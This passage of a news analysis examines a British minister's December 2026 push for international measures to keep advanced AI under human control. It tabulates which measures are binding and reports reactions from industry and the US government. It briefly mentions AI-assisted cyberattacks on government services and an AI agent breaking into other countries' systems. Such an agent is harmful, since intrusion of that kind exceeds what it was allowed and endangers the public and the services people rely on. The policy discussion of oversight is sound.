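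Burnham cited a recent cyberattack that had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline to show why the danger was urgent. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this and that investigations were continuing. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection could explain some of that increase, but the National Cyber Security Centre was already telling the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

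These attacks are evidence of misuse rather than loss of control. Better computer security would help against them whether or not AI improves itself. Burnham could make a distant problem seem more immediate by combining the two dangers, but a reader can accept his account of the attack without accepting his account of the tipping point.

### Which measures bind anyone

Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its leaders' summit in November 2027. He admitted the world needed to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards would cover how developers monitor advanced models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risk.

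The table shows how much force each measure had in early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Human control principle and four guardrails | Nobody; they are proposals to other governments and requests to companies |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; G20 agreements are normally political promises that no court enforces |
| AISI's planned standards | Nobody; companies would follow them voluntarily |
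| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Ministers, who must normally support its decisions in public |
| Another £500 million in the Budget | The government, as a spending plan |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers, once Parliament passes it |

The bill is the only measure here that would place legal duties on companies. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglected security would face tougher fines. These duties are meant to protect computer systems and would not require an AI developer to keep control of its research. The bill did not yet cover government services, including those of the department Burnham had cited as the target of an attack, so he promised an amendment committing the government to review whether it should.

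The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It funds AISI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not give a breakdown, so it is unclear how much will go towards keeping AI under control. Even a tenth of the new money would nearly match AISI's annual cost.

### Reactions at home and abroad

Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider requiring AI laboratories to be transparent if they want to operate in the country. He said they were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that the government should not need their permission. He particularly wanted to know what data went into their models. Incident reports and test results would be a better place to start, because training data would reveal little about whether people could still control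 a model. His wider criticism is sound, because Burnham had asked for openness without saying what would happen to a company that refused.

On the day of the hearing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but there is no evidence that the call prompted the delay. The delay was a more concrete restraint than anything the British government had asked for, though Anthropic could end it at any time. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside the company. These evaluators could help with Burnham's third guardrail if they are free to publish their findings.

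The greatest obstacle abroad is the American government. Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that America already had one. He had taken the same line at the UN that month, and was not responding to Burnham.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Manchester Compact or insist on weaker wording. Burnham might still get agreement on a narrow part of it, such as telling other governments quickly when an AI agent breaks into their systems. That would help countries respond to accidents like the summer's without asking the United States to slow its companies down. A promise that people will always control AI would be easier to sign if it did not say what anyone must stop building, but it would then do much less to prevent the danger described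 in AISI's letter.
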